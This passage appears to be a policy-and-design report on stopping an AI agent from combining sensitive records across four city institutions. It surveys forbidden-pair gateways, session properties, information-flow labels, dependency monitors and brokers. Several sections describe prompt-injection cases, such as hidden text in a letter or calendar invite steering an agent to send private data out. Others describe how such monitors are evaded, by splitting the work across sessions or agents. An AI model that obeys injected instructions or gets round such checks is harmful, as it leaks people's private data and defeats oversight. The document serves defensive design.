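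The computer must therefore record what each person has opened. Brewer and Nash give the example of a manager who wants one analyst to cover for a sick colleague. A list of the analyst's current permissions does not show whether she has already read a competitor's files, so the manager cannot tell from it whether the change is safe.

The rule also affects how many analysts a firm needs. A firm that advises five competing car makers needs at least five. If all five also open Oil Company A's files, the firm needs a sixth analyst to open Oil Company B's.

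The model fits the city's case imperfectly, because each dataset belongs to one class and conflicts with every other dataset in that class. Clinic records might be harmful when combined with either rent records or school records, while rent and school records might be harmless together. If the city put all three in one class, it would forbid the harmless pair too.

### Forbidden pairs

A list of forbidden pairs can express this more precisely. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives each agent a scope with four parts:

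S = (R, A, D, X)

R is the set of resources the agent may use, A the types of action it may take, and D the classes of data it may handle, such as public or confidential. X lists pairs of action types that may not both occur in one session. When one principal delegates to another, the system combines their scopes:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

When a supervisor delegates to a sub-agent, the permissions shrink but the list of forbidden pairs grows. Suppose the supervisor's scope forbids reading arrears and emailing someone outside the city in the same session, and the sub-agent's role forbids combining reading arrears with deleting records. After delegation, both bans apply and the sub-agent cannot remove either.

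The four institutions do not delegate to one another, so their permissions would still accumulate. But the city could use the rule for X on its own. Each institution would attach its forbidden pairs to its grant, and the city's software would apply all of them. A new grant could then bring restrictions as well as access. The clinic could write "not in the same session as rent records" without knowing whether the housing authority had granted anything. For this to work, the software would have to treat "read clinic records" and "read rent records" as different types of action, because a rule about pairs could not separate them if both were classed simply as reading.

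In Muruaga's design, a gateway between the agent and its tools records the types of action used so far and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden pair. Muruaga proves that no sequence of permitted actions can then produce a prohibited outcome, provided that each such outcome requires at least one forbidden pair. The gateway must also check requests one at a time. Otherwise, if one sub-agent requested a clinic record while another requested a rent record, both requests could pass before the gateway recorded either.

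The design lets whoever starts a session lift a ban on a pair of actions by declaring in advance a task that needs both. A caseworker could therefore lift the clinic's ban by declaring the ranking task, unless the city disabled this option. Muruaga also allows bans on longer sequences, such as reading a record, copying it to an internal file and sending that file to a colleague, and nobody can lift those by declaring a task.

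Muruaga tested the gateway on 544 cases of data theft from InjecAgent, a public benchmark, and assumed that the model would attempt every theft. The full list of pairs blocked all of them, but when Muruaga removed a single pair, 39.9% succeeded. The benchmark also has 510 cases of direct harm, and 60.4% of these attacks succeeded even with the full list, because one permitted action was enough to do the damage.

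The gateway also blocked useful work. In 949 task-and-attack pairs from another benchmark, AgentDojo, the agents' task completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve such actions. The data-theft cases involve reading something and then sending it out. They show that a gateway can enforce a list reliably, but not that four institutions could identify which of their records are too revealing to read together.

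### Restrictions that outlast access

An agent that gives up its clinic access before it requests rent records would satisfy a conventional dynamic rule, because it never holds both at once. But it may still have the appointments in its working memory. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) points out that withdrawing access does not erase what an agent has already read.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes an agent that starts with little access and borrows more for limited periods. Each kind of access has properties, such as "sensitive data". The session acquires these properties when the agent gets the access and keeps them after the access ends. The session ends only when the software discards the agent's memory. Before granting new access, the system checks whether its properties, combined with those the session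 already has, would complete a forbidden set.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* supplies one such set. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- it processes input that may be untrustworthy;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate externally.

If the city's agent has read a tenant's letter and then an arrears record, it may not email the landlord in the same session. This stops an instruction hidden in the letter from making the agent send out the arrears information.

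Parkinson and colleagues also make access more expensive as a session approaches a forbidden set. If P is that set and Π the session's properties, the system multiplies the cost of all borrowed access by:

s = 1 / (1 − |P ∩ Π| / |P|)

Under the Rule of Two, s is 1.5 when the agent has one of the three properties and 3 when it has two. The system refuses the third however much budget the agent has left. The agent draws on this budget for access, and it refills over time. If it runs out, the agent loses all its borrowed access.

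The Rule of Two does not limit how much access an agent accumulates, because it counts all private data as one property. An agent that reads four silos is no closer to the limit than an agent that reads one. The city would have to add its own forbidden combination, such as health data with debt data. After the agent opened the clinic's calendar, the system would then refuse any request for rent records for the rest of the session.

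The proposal includes a simulated example but no test on real agents. In the simulation, a hidden instruction leads a coding assistant to open private code and try to publish it. The system blocks the attempt, and blocks another about 15 minutes after withdrawing the assistant's access to the code, because the session still has the "sensitive data" property.

### Which records the city's agent could still open

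Suppose the four institutions agree that a session may not combine clinic records with rent or school records. Clinic and rent records together would show a creditor which tenants are ill, and clinic and school records together would connect a parent's illness with a child's absences. The records the agent can open next then depend on which ones it has already opened in that session.

| Opened so far in the session | Agent may still open | Agent may not open |
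|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Benefits | Housing, school |
| Housing | Benefits, school | Clinic |
| School | Benefits, housing | Clinic |
| Benefits | Clinic, housing, school | None |
| Benefits and clinic | None | Housing, school |

These two bans rule out six of the 11 possible combinations, because they also exclude every larger combination that contains a banned pair. The agent can still rank families by arrears, income and attendance, but it must leave the clinic's calendar closed from the start, because opening it would end the ranking.

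The bans do not prevent every harmful conclusion. Clinic and benefits records are not on the list of banned pairs, so the agent may still read them together and can infer from Ms Rivera's appointments and her fall in income that she is too ill to work.

The city could check the rules both before and during a session, as the system in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) does. That system examines the requested combination of tools before it issues a temporary token. It then classifies each resource when the agent opens it, and cancels the session if the agent breaks a rule. The first check would stop a session that requested both clinic and rent access. The second could catch a rent record in which a housing officer had written that the tenant was having treatment.

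### What a fresh session changes

If the software discards the agent's memory and starts a new session, the agent can open the rent records that were previously closed to it. This is safe only if nothing from the clinic survives. The agent may have saved a note to avoid visiting Ms Rivera on Tuesdays and Fridays, or a cache may still contain the answer about her appointments. The new session could then read health information without acquiring the health property. Parkinson and colleagues explicitly assume that the system discards memory and caches. They also let only the system create sessions, when an owner starts a task, so an agent cannot clear its own history by requesting a new session.

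Muruaga's gateway records the history of each session separately. It blocked 23 of the 24 attack variants that Muruaga designed against it, but not one that read data in one session and sent it out in another. Muruaga acknowledges that this gap is a consequence of keeping the histories separate.

The caseworker also remembers what the first session reported. Brewer and Nash apply their rule to the human user rather than to each program the user runs, because otherwise a user could open two competitors' files by using two programs. Under such a rule, a caseworker who had seen clinic records could not open rent records, even through a new session. The city would need at least two caseworkers, one for clinic and benefits records and one for housing, benefits and school records. It would also have to keep a separate history for each caseworker. If it recorded all requests under the agent's name,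 the first caseworker to open a clinic file would block the other 29 from the rent records.

The drawback is that each caseworker's choices would narrow permanently, because the restrictions in the 1989 model never expire. A city might reasonably let them lapse after some months, when old appointments no longer reveal much, but someone would have to choose the period.

### When the clinic answers only yes or no

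The clinic could keep its calendar closed and tell the agent only whether there is a health reason to call each family early. The agent would learn much less than it would from the appointments. If the clinic classified a "yes" as health data, the bans would apply as before and the agent could not read rent records. Otherwise, the agent could read them and use the clinic's answer in the ranking.

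The 1989 model similarly lets people read sanitised information about any company, but only if they cannot work out which company it concerns. Brewer and Nash assume that information can be sanitised this well and do not address the problem of inference. A "yes" about Ms Rivera would not count as sanitised, because the city knows whom it asked about. The clinic would be declassifying the answer, that is, deliberately removing a restriction from information derived from protected records.

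Declassifying one answer might be reasonable, but many answers can reveal the original record. If the agent may ask whether Ms Rivera has an appointment on Monday, then on Tuesday, and so on through Friday, five answers reveal which weekdays she has appointments. With yes-or-no questions, k answers can distinguish up to 2^k possibilities, so ten can distinguish up to 1,024. The clinic, not the agent, should therefore choose the question and limit how often the agent can ask it.

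### Labels that travel with data

Information-flow control allows an agent to combine records but restricts what can happen to the result. The software labels each record with its source, and anything derived from several records gets all their labels:

L(r) = L(d₁) ∪ … ∪ L(dⱼ)

A recipient may receive r only if entitled to every label on it. A payment plan based on rent and clinic records would have both labels, so the agent could not send it to a landlord entitled only to rent information, even if the plan did not mention the clinic. The rule would apply even to the $40 instalment based on Ms Rivera's appointments, because the number inherits the clinic's label.

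Such labels can also enforce a Chinese Wall. Brewer and Nash had argued that the labels used in military systems could not express a rule that gives users a free first choice and then restricts what they can access. Sandhu (1992) responded in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls* by arranging labels in a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a combined label above them both.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, a defence for private data that a personal assistant holds. FlowSeal labels records by source, so the model does not have to judge what is sensitive. Software outside the model then checks every attempt to write or share something. A separate language model compares the proposed output with the protected records to decide whether it reveals them. This comparison can still go wrong, but an outsider has less influence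 over it because the separate model does not see the conversation.

Between 0% and 3.3% of the protected items leaked across eight kinds of attack on three benchmarks. The assistant scored 72.4% on ordinary tasks, slightly below the 75.9% for the best of five other defences. However, Shim and colleagues tested whether an assistant discloses one person's data to outsiders, whereas in the city's case the caseworker who receives the combined result is an authorised user. The institutions would have to decide which labels that caseworker may see.

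Labels can also spread too far. A language model's output does not show which parts of its memory influenced a sentence, so software designed to be cautious puts the clinic's label on everything the model writes after opening the calendar. A routine reminder about rent would then carry that label, and the agent could not send it.

### Tracing an action back to its sources

A monitor can be more selective if it tracks what each action depends on. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes PCAS, a system whose monitor builds a dependency graph. Each message, tool call and result is a point in the graph, and arrows link it to the earlier events it depended on.

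Suppose the city's agent reads the clinic's calendar and sends a summary to a sub-agent, which uses the summary to draft a letter to a landlord. The sub-agent's log contains only the summary. Before letting the sub-agent send the letter, the monitor traces the letter back to the summary, and the summary back to the calendar. If a rule forbids sending a landlord anything that depends on clinic records, the monitor blocks the letter and gives the reason, so the sub-agent can try again without the summary. People write the rules in a formal language, and the monitor applies them without calling a model.

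On simulated customer-service tasks, PCAS raised compliance with company policy from 48% to 93% across several leading models, and the monitored agents broke no rules. The paper calls these figures pass rates, so the remaining 7% are probably tasks that agents failed to complete. A later version of the paper, which renames the system FORGE, reports much smaller gains in completed tasks, from 74.7% to 81.5% for an airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for a shop. The larger gain may be partly due to how the first version set up or scored the tasks.

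Palumbo and colleagues also tested the monitor on a group of agents that researched drug side effects and were supposed to get a supervisor's approval before consulting official drug labels. The agents made 40 unauthorised queries over 15 runs without the monitor and none with it. They reached the right answer in all 15 runs either way, and the monitor raised the average run time from 59 seconds to 67. It interfered little with the agents' work because an agent that it blocked could get approval and try again.

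A stricter rule can have much greater drawbacks. In the later version, the researchers used GPT-4o, an older model, to compare several defences on AgentDojo. All the agents also had a basic defence that repeated the user's request after each set of tool results.

| Added to the basic defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| A list of tools chosen for each task | 73.4% | 3.1% |
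| Rules that trace the source of each action | 62.5% | 0.9% |
| Strict information-flow labels | 33.2% | 0.6% |

The strict labels blocked any important action once the agent had read untrusted content. The tracing rules allowed such an action if the user had requested it and its details came from an acceptable source. Tracing was nearly as safe as the strict labels and let agents complete almost twice as many tasks, though still about a quarter fewer than with only the basic defence. Tracing looks like the better choice for the city if someone can write precise enough rules.

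### Unlisted combinations and divided work

All these designs enforce rules that people wrote beforehand. Muruaga needed between three and nine forbidden pairs for each set of tools, and started from the outcomes to prevent rather than from every possible combination. That keeps the list short but leaves out any outcome nobody thought of. The defenders in Patil and colleagues' experiment also depended on a list the researchers supplied.

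A numerical limit would not require such foresight. If a session could read at most two silos, an agent with access to ten could form only 45 of the 1,013 combinations. But this limit would stop the agent from ranking families by arrears, income and attendance, while allowing it to combine clinic and rent records. A city could use a numerical limit for combinations nobody has reviewed and make exceptions for those the institutions have approved. It would then at least have to ask the institutions before an agent used a third silo.

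People or programs can also get around a limit by dividing the work. In Wei and Xiong's example, two agents that may each make one purchase can together make two. Similarly, one agent could read clinic records, another could read rent records, and both could send summaries to a third, without any agent opening both sets of records.

The 1989 model includes a rule against a similar leak between people. Suppose one analyst can read files on Oil Company A and a bank, and another can read files on Oil Company B and the same bank. The first analyst could copy Oil Company A's secrets into the bank's files, where the second could read them. Brewer and Nash therefore forbid anyone who can read unsanitised files about one company from writing to another company's files. Applied literally, this rule would stop the city's agent from updating a rent record after it had read a benefits record, even to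 note that a caseworker had called.

The newer designs are meant to prevent the leak without stopping all writing. In the design by Parkinson and colleagues, sub-agents inherit the properties of the session that started them. In PCAS, the dependency graph covers all the agents that its monitor observes. Both approaches fail when information passes through a system outside their control. If the clinic's own agent sends a summary to the benefits agency and an official there copies it into an income record, the city's monitor will classify the information only as an income record from the benefits agency, so it will not apply the clinic's ban.

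## Who can enforce a limit when no institution sees the whole

A rule against combining clinic and rent records works only if whoever enforces it knows which of the two the agent has already opened. The clinic logs requests for appointment data and the housing authority logs requests for arrears data, but neither log shows that the same session made both. The city's software could keep a complete record, but the city runs the agent and wants the ranking, so the other institutions would be relying on the party they are trying to limit.

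The institutions could send all their logs to one place. Surapani and colleagues warn that a complete log of an agent's work is a valuable target because it may contain the user's task, the model's intermediate reasoning, retrieved personal data and token details. A central log might also keep the Riveras' combined records for years, whereas the agent's working memory lasts only for a session.

To enforce a rule about which kinds of records a session may combine, software needs only four yes-or-no entries showing whether the session has opened each of the four silos. A full log of the same session could cover 1,600 records, four for each of 400 families. Investigators would want that detail after a complaint, but until then each institution can keep its own part of the log.

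### One organisation, a federation or no common rules

Reid and colleagues sort systems of agents by the rules the agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent and can change or stop any of them. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under a shared agreement and use shared technical systems, such as a common way to verify identities. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries follow an international framework. In open environments, agents meet unfamiliar agents with no common rules, and an organisation should assume that any of them may be hostile.

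The city can on its own govern its sub-agents. If a sub-agent used a translation service it had found on the web, that sub-agent would be working in an open environment. The four institutions are between being a federation and having no common rules, because each has agreed terms with the city but none has an agreement with the other three. To become a federation, they would need a joint agreement and a shared means of enforcing it.

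The framework's main practical advantage is that it identifies who can act on each risk. The clinic can narrow its own grant, but only a joint agreement can limit the agent's total access. Reid and colleagues offer a selection of controls without prescribing any, and they leave out cases in which a person breaks the agreed rules. The four institutions have to consider those cases, because a city under pressure to prevent evictions might be tempted to break the rules.

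### What gets lost at the boundary

Organisations normally cannot inspect each other's agents, including how they are set up and what they are currently doing. Their logs and identity systems are not linked by default. A landlord might receive a letter that mentions Ms Rivera's clinic visits. The clinic's log would contain a valid request for appointments and the city's log would contain an outgoing letter, but an investigator might have no reliable way to connect them, a problem known as a broken attribution chain. Such tracing seems rare even within organisations. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments.

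Reid and colleagues suggest that each participant keep and sign the record of its own agents' actions, with a shared identity system to link the records. This avoids a central store of everyone's records. A signature would show that the participant had committed to an entry, but not that the entry was true. The records help investigators after the event, but they cannot block a request while the agent is working.

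Conditions attached to data can also be lost when the data moves between institutions. If a patient allowed the clinic to share her appointments only until June, the city's copy might contain the dates without that condition, and the clinic could not take the copy back. Reid and colleagues recommend that participants identify in advance what data will pass between them, check those transfers against their own legal and contractual duties, and agree on how they will respond to a leak.

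Restrictions can be lost from permissions in the same way. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* gives an example in which a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the system issues a credential for sending any mail. The mail service checks the credential correctly and still cannot stop the agent from writing to Bob. A joint rule among the four institutions would fail like this if the city agreed to it in full but then issued its agent a token that specified only "read", without the rule's restrictions.

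Withdrawing permission in the middle of a task is harder still. Reid and colleagues describe an owner who authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000 when they meant $10,000. The owner corrects the limit during several days of negotiation, but the agent checked its authority only at the start. It closes a deal above the new limit, and the owner has to use the marketplace's dispute process. Reid and colleagues conclude that a change of permission must interrupt an agent that is already working.

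One way to do this is to number each version of an agent's authority. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trade approved under version 41 that is still queued when the agent's limit falls and version 42 takes effect. The enforcement point rejects the trade because its approval is out of date. Shajari tested the design only in a simulated trading system, but the idea also applies across institutions. If the clinic withdrew its grant at 10:00, its server could refuse a request that the city's software had approved at 9:58.

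A withdrawal prevents less the further the work has gone. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* explains that a withdrawal can block future reads, but that stopping a request already submitted takes the cooperation of the service carrying it out, and that nobody can recall information that has reached its recipient. The clinic would also need the city to discard any appointments in the agent's working memory, and the clinic could not confirm from its own server that the city had done so.

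### Four places to put the check

Surapani and colleagues compare several places where software could check an agent's actions. They repeatedly find that a check close to the records is harder to bypass than one close to the model, but has less information about the task and why the agent is requesting those records.

They illustrate this with a user who asks a calendar assistant to summarize the week's meetings. One invitation contains hidden text asking for the user's salary details to be sent to an outside address. The email service can check the token, which is valid, and the recipient, who is outside, but it has no record of where the request came from. It must either block all outside mail or let this message through. The software that runs the agent can trace the request to the invitation and refuse it, but a sub-agent might send mail by another route, so the email service needs its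 own check as well.

The same trade-off applies between institutions. The city operates the agent, and each of the four institutions holds data. They could also route every request through a shared gateway or appoint an independent broker that approves requests without handling the records.

| Enforcement point | What it can see | What it can refuse | Whom the others must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
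| The city, as operator | The task, all the records the agent reads and its working memory | Any request its software carries, and any later use of the contents | The city, which wants the ranking |
| A shared gateway | Every request and reply on its route, but not what the agent does with them afterwards | Any request or reply on that route | Whoever runs the gateway, since all four sets of records pass through it |
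| Each data holder | Requests for its own records, and whatever the city tells it about the task | Its own records only | The city's account of the task and of what else the agent has read |
| An independent broker | Which kinds of records each session has requested, but not their contents | Approval for a request that would complete a forbidden combination | The broker's tally, and the other data holders' willingness to insist on its approval |

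A broker seems the best place to keep the tally. When a caseworker starts a ranking, the city's software would request a session number from the broker. It would then request a ticket before opening each new kind of record. The broker would check what the software had already opened in that session and either sign the ticket or refuse, and the data holder would release records only with a signed ticket. The clinic could then enforce a ban on combining its records with rent records without knowing which other institutions had joined.

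Like Muruaga's gateway, the broker has to check requests one at a time. The data holders should also keep requiring the city's own tokens along with the broker's tickets. Then a thief could not get the data just by stealing the tokens, as the intruder in the Drift case stole Drift's, or just by breaking into the broker.

The broker still could not tell whether the city had discarded the agent's memory before starting a new session. It also could not detect a caseworker who copied an answer from one session into another. The institutions would have to trust the city on both points or inspect its systems. They could have the broker run the agent instead, but then the broker would hold everything they had wanted to keep apart.

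### The missing limit on aggregation

No technique that Surapani and colleagues reviewed fully solves the problem of accumulation. They rated ten families of techniques against seven requirements, including a limit on what an agent may learn by combining its sources. That limit was the only requirement on which no family rated better than partial. They rated information-flow control and tokens that record an action's history as partial, and gave the other eight families no credit.

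Surapani and colleagues also rated three arrangements that an organisation might deploy: a server using the Model Context Protocol inside one organisation, Amazon's managed service for agents, and a workflow in which one organisation's agent delegates to another's. None limited aggregation. The workflow between organisations met none of the seven requirements, even partly. They found no documented implementation of that workflow, so they assembled it from the capabilities of existing protocols. Its rating is therefore weak evidence about systems that companies may have built privately.

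Two of the researchers rated the technique families by judgement, and a rating of "none" means only that their sources contained no suitable technique. They were also looking for a limit on the total information an agent uses, measured against what its task needs, which is more demanding than a ban on particular pairs. A broker could extend session-history rules to several institutions, but it would still enforce only the bans that people had listed.

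### What identity standards carry between institutions

Before issuing a ticket, the broker must identify the user whose agent is requesting it. OpenID Connect, a standard from the OpenID Foundation, lets one organisation confirm a user's identity to another. Surapani and colleagues caution that this confirmation does not authorise anything an agent then does for that user.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, is working on agents specifically. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents could prove their identity and authority. In August, Surapani and colleagues recorded it as an individual proposal that no working group had adopted. By 9 September, the IETF's group on identity for programs had adopted it and replaced it with its own draft. The July draft (IETF,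 2026), which is not yet a standard, explains how to apply or extend existing protocols, including OAuth, and defines no new ones. It is meant to identify gaps for later work.

These standards give programs a limited way to state the purpose of a request. A published extension of OAuth lets a program attach structured details to a request, so the city could include a field containing "eviction outreach". But no standard supplies a shared vocabulary for tasks, so the clinic's server might not be able to determine what the phrase permits. The Model Context Protocol's current authorisation rules, which cover the connection between an agent's software and a server, do not represent a task's purpose.

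These documents record only who delegated to whom. The draft by Prasad and colleagues on actor chains would preserve that record as a token passes from one service to the next. The clinic could see that a caseworker had delegated to the city's agent and the agent to a sub-agent, but not that the agent had read rent records ten minutes earlier. According to Surapani and colleagues, the July draft on agents covers how to keep context across delegation but does not address limits on aggregation. Even if all four institutions adopted these documents, they would still need the broker's tally.

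In the SC Media commentary *After the identity fix*, the engineer Nik Kale argues that identity controls establish who is making a request but not whether anyone asked for it. He proposes that software outside the model sign a digest, a short code computed from the user's original request and the intended operation. The digest would be sent with every call, and a tool would refuse any operation that did not match it. This could stop an instruction hidden in a tenant's letter from sending out records, but it would not limit the ranking, because a caseworker asked for it.

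The US standards institute, NIST, is at an earlier stage. In its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asks whether an agent's identity should be tied to organisational boundaries, how anyone would enforce that, and whether the information in that identity should be fixed or change with the task. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing that also mentions a planned demonstration project. NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, announces a summary of the comments and invites further feedback on a rolling basis. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes the paper as focused on agents with access to enterprise systems, so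 the project may help single organisations before it helps several enforce a limit together.

### A joint agreement for the city's agent

The agreement below is an illustration, and no city has adopted it. Its main parts come from the agreements the 1988 Act requires for computer matching, but it covers all the institutions together and adds rules that software can apply while the agent works.

| Clause | Terms in the city's case | What software can check | What people must do |
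|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Choosing which tenants to telephone this week about arrears | That a caseworker started the session as a ranking, and that it has only the tools for that purpose | Make sure that caseworkers use the list only for calls |
| Permitted combinations | Rent, income and attendance records, but never clinic records in the same session as rent or attendance records | That no request completes a forbidden pair | Decide which combinations reveal too much, and whether the ranking needs all three sources |
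| Expiry | Twelve months, with every token ending on the same day | The dates | Judge whether the calls helped enough tenants to justify renewal |
| Reviewing board | One member from each institution and one tenants' representative, with the city presenting its case but not voting | That the board has signed the version now in force | Judge the agent's total access, and not just each grant |
| Notice to the tenant | A letter before the tenant's records enter the ranking, naming the sources and a person to contact | That the city sent the letter | Explain it to tenants who ask, and consider their objections |
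| Human verification | No institution may refuse, reduce or end help because of the agent's result until an employee has checked the original record and heard from the tenant | That a named employee completed the check first | Find out whether the record is right |

The board would review combinations of access across all the institutions, which none of the four officials could do alone. If a fifth institution wanted to join, it would add 15 possible combinations to the existing 11, and the board would consider all 26 before the city received another token. Each institution would keep a veto over its own records, so a majority could not force the clinic to share appointments. The agreement would not create a legal right to share anything, so each institution would still need that right under the law that governs it.

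Boards under the 1988 Act have rarely refused a match, and this one might be no stricter. But it has at least one member, the tenants' representative, whose institution does not gain from the ranking. The board could also require the city to test first whether arrears and income alone are enough for the ranking.

Human verification matters more when an agent's finding could lead to something more serious than a telephone call. For example, the agent might notice that the benefits agency lists a second wage earner at Ms Rivera's address, and an official might want to reduce her rent subsidy. The purpose clause already forbids that use, but if the board later approved it, someone would still have to check, and might learn that the second person moved out in March. Kale suggests that agents draft actions with serious consequences but not carry them out until a separate step confirms them. The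 software could then require the employee's signature at that step.

A signature does not show that the employee checked the match. Reid and colleagues recommend testing reviewers by slipping known errors into their work and counting how many they catch. If the city planted 20 false matches in a month and its staff approved 8 of them, the board would have good reason to suspend the clause that lets anyone act on the results. The software could not have detected these mistakes, because all 20 forms would have been complete.

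Software cannot make the city honest. The data holders' strongest sanction is to stop supplying records, which each can do on its own. For that to work, the agreement should give them the right to inspect the city's logs and its settings for discarding memory, and require the city to report any breach to all of them, not only to the institution whose records leaked.

### Getting an answer without pooling the records

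The city could avoid some of these controls if its agent never held the records together. Every institution, not just the clinic, could give the agent only the answer to a fixed yes-or-no question. For example, the benefits agency could say whether a family's income has fallen by more than a third without revealing the income.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that asks whether a draft is approved for release outside the organisation. A "yes" contains almost no information but can cause confidential data to be sent out, so the software must check that whoever answered had the authority to decide. The clinic's scheduling agent should not be able to approve the release of a patient's appointments just because the city's agent asked it a yes-or-no question.

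Institutions could also do the computation where the data is. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 trial by Swift, the banks' messaging network, in which 13 banks jointly improved fraud detection by sharing patterns rather than customer data. But the banks wanted a better general method of detecting fraud, while the city needs to know whom to call, so any answer about the Riveras has to identify them.

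The institutions could instead give each family points and reveal only the total. Say that the housing authority gives the Riveras 3 points, the benefits agency 2 and the school district 1. Each pair of institutions first agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its points and the other subtracts. With secret numbers of 5, 2 and 4, the city might receive:

(3 + 5 + 2) + (2 − 5 + 4) + (1 − 2 − 4) = 10 + 1 − 5 = 6

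The secret numbers cancel, so the city learns that the total is 6 without learning any institution's own score from the figures it receives. But a caseworker who can already look up the arrears can work out the housing authority's 3 points, subtract them, and learn that the other two institutions gave 3 between them. The same weakness revealed Baker's grade. If each institution can give at most 3 points, a total of 9 reveals every score. The method also requires all three institutions to know which families are on the list, so the school district learns who is behind on rent unless it scores every family it has.

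The city could also give each institution its own agent and let the agents exchange only results. Tomašev and colleagues note that tasks needing little background are easier to separate and hand to less trusted parties. Finding the families whose attendance has fallen is such a task. Deciding whether the Riveras' situation is urgent may not be, because the reason for a child's absences could change the answer. An agent that receives only "attendance: down" might give a family too low a priority, but sending it the reason as well would begin to pool the institutions' records again. Letting the agents share their histories of questions, as the pooled defenders did in Patil and colleagues' experiment, would also bring the records back together.

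Placeholders are a simpler remedy for letters. Reid and colleagues describe agents that write with placeholders such as a customer number, while separate software fills in the real values and checks that the recipient is allowed to see them. The city's agent could draft 400 letters this way without reading a name or address, but it would still need families' actual arrears and income to rank them.

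Fixed yes-or-no questions look like the best starting point for the ranking. The board can read them easily, each institution can withdraw its own, and the city can measure how much accuracy it loses. Masked totals reveal less, but they make it hard for a caseworker to explain to Ms Rivera why she got a call or to correct a mistake in her score.

### Delay, refused help and approval fatigue

The checks would not take long. Surapani and colleagues estimate that fully checking an agent's request, including its task and the chain of authority behind it, may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. At 100 milliseconds each, checking 1,600 requests one after another would add less than three minutes to a weekly ranking. The board would be much slower. If it met every two months, a useful change that the city proposed today would not help a tenant with a court date next Friday.

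The agreement would also leave some families without help. A family might have up-to-date income reports and good school attendance, with a parent's frequent clinic visits the only sign of trouble ahead, and the agent would not find them. Surapani and colleagues complain that studies of access controls almost always omit how often the controls block legitimate work, even though a system that refuses everything would score perfectly on security. The city should therefore count the tenants who reached court without getting a call and check whether a forbidden combination of records would have identified them. That check would require combining records for at least a sample of these tenants, which the board would have to approve as a separate purpose. Meanwhile, clinic staff who are worried about a patient can ask whether she would like a housing caseworker to call her.

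Approval requests can fail because people get too many of them. If a caseworker had to approve the agent's access to each of 400 families and spent 30 seconds on each, the approvals would take three hours and 20 minutes, and the caseworker would probably give the last hundred little thought. Reid and colleagues describe how repeated requests wear down reviewers' attention until they approve by reflex. Surapani and colleagues add that people who tire of being asked tend to grant broad, permanent permission, which would bring back the accumulation the approvals were meant to prevent.

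A better arrangement is one approval for each ranking. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* would allow the city to reuse that approval for related steps as long as the conditions stay the same. Staff would then focus on new combinations and on decisions that could hurt someone. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum load for each reviewer and, when the queue exceeds it, slowing the agent, pausing less important work or adding staff. Tomašev and colleagues consider it crucial to know how many agents one person can reliably oversee, but they do not answer the question.

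Whether any of this happens could depend on who pays for it. Surapani and colleagues point out that the organisations holding the data must pay for finer checks while others get much of the benefit, a division that also slowed the adoption of email authentication. The clinic would have to change its server and send someone to board meetings to support a ranking that helps the housing authority collect rent. Since the city wants the agent, the agreement could require the city to pay for the broker and for the other institutions' checks.
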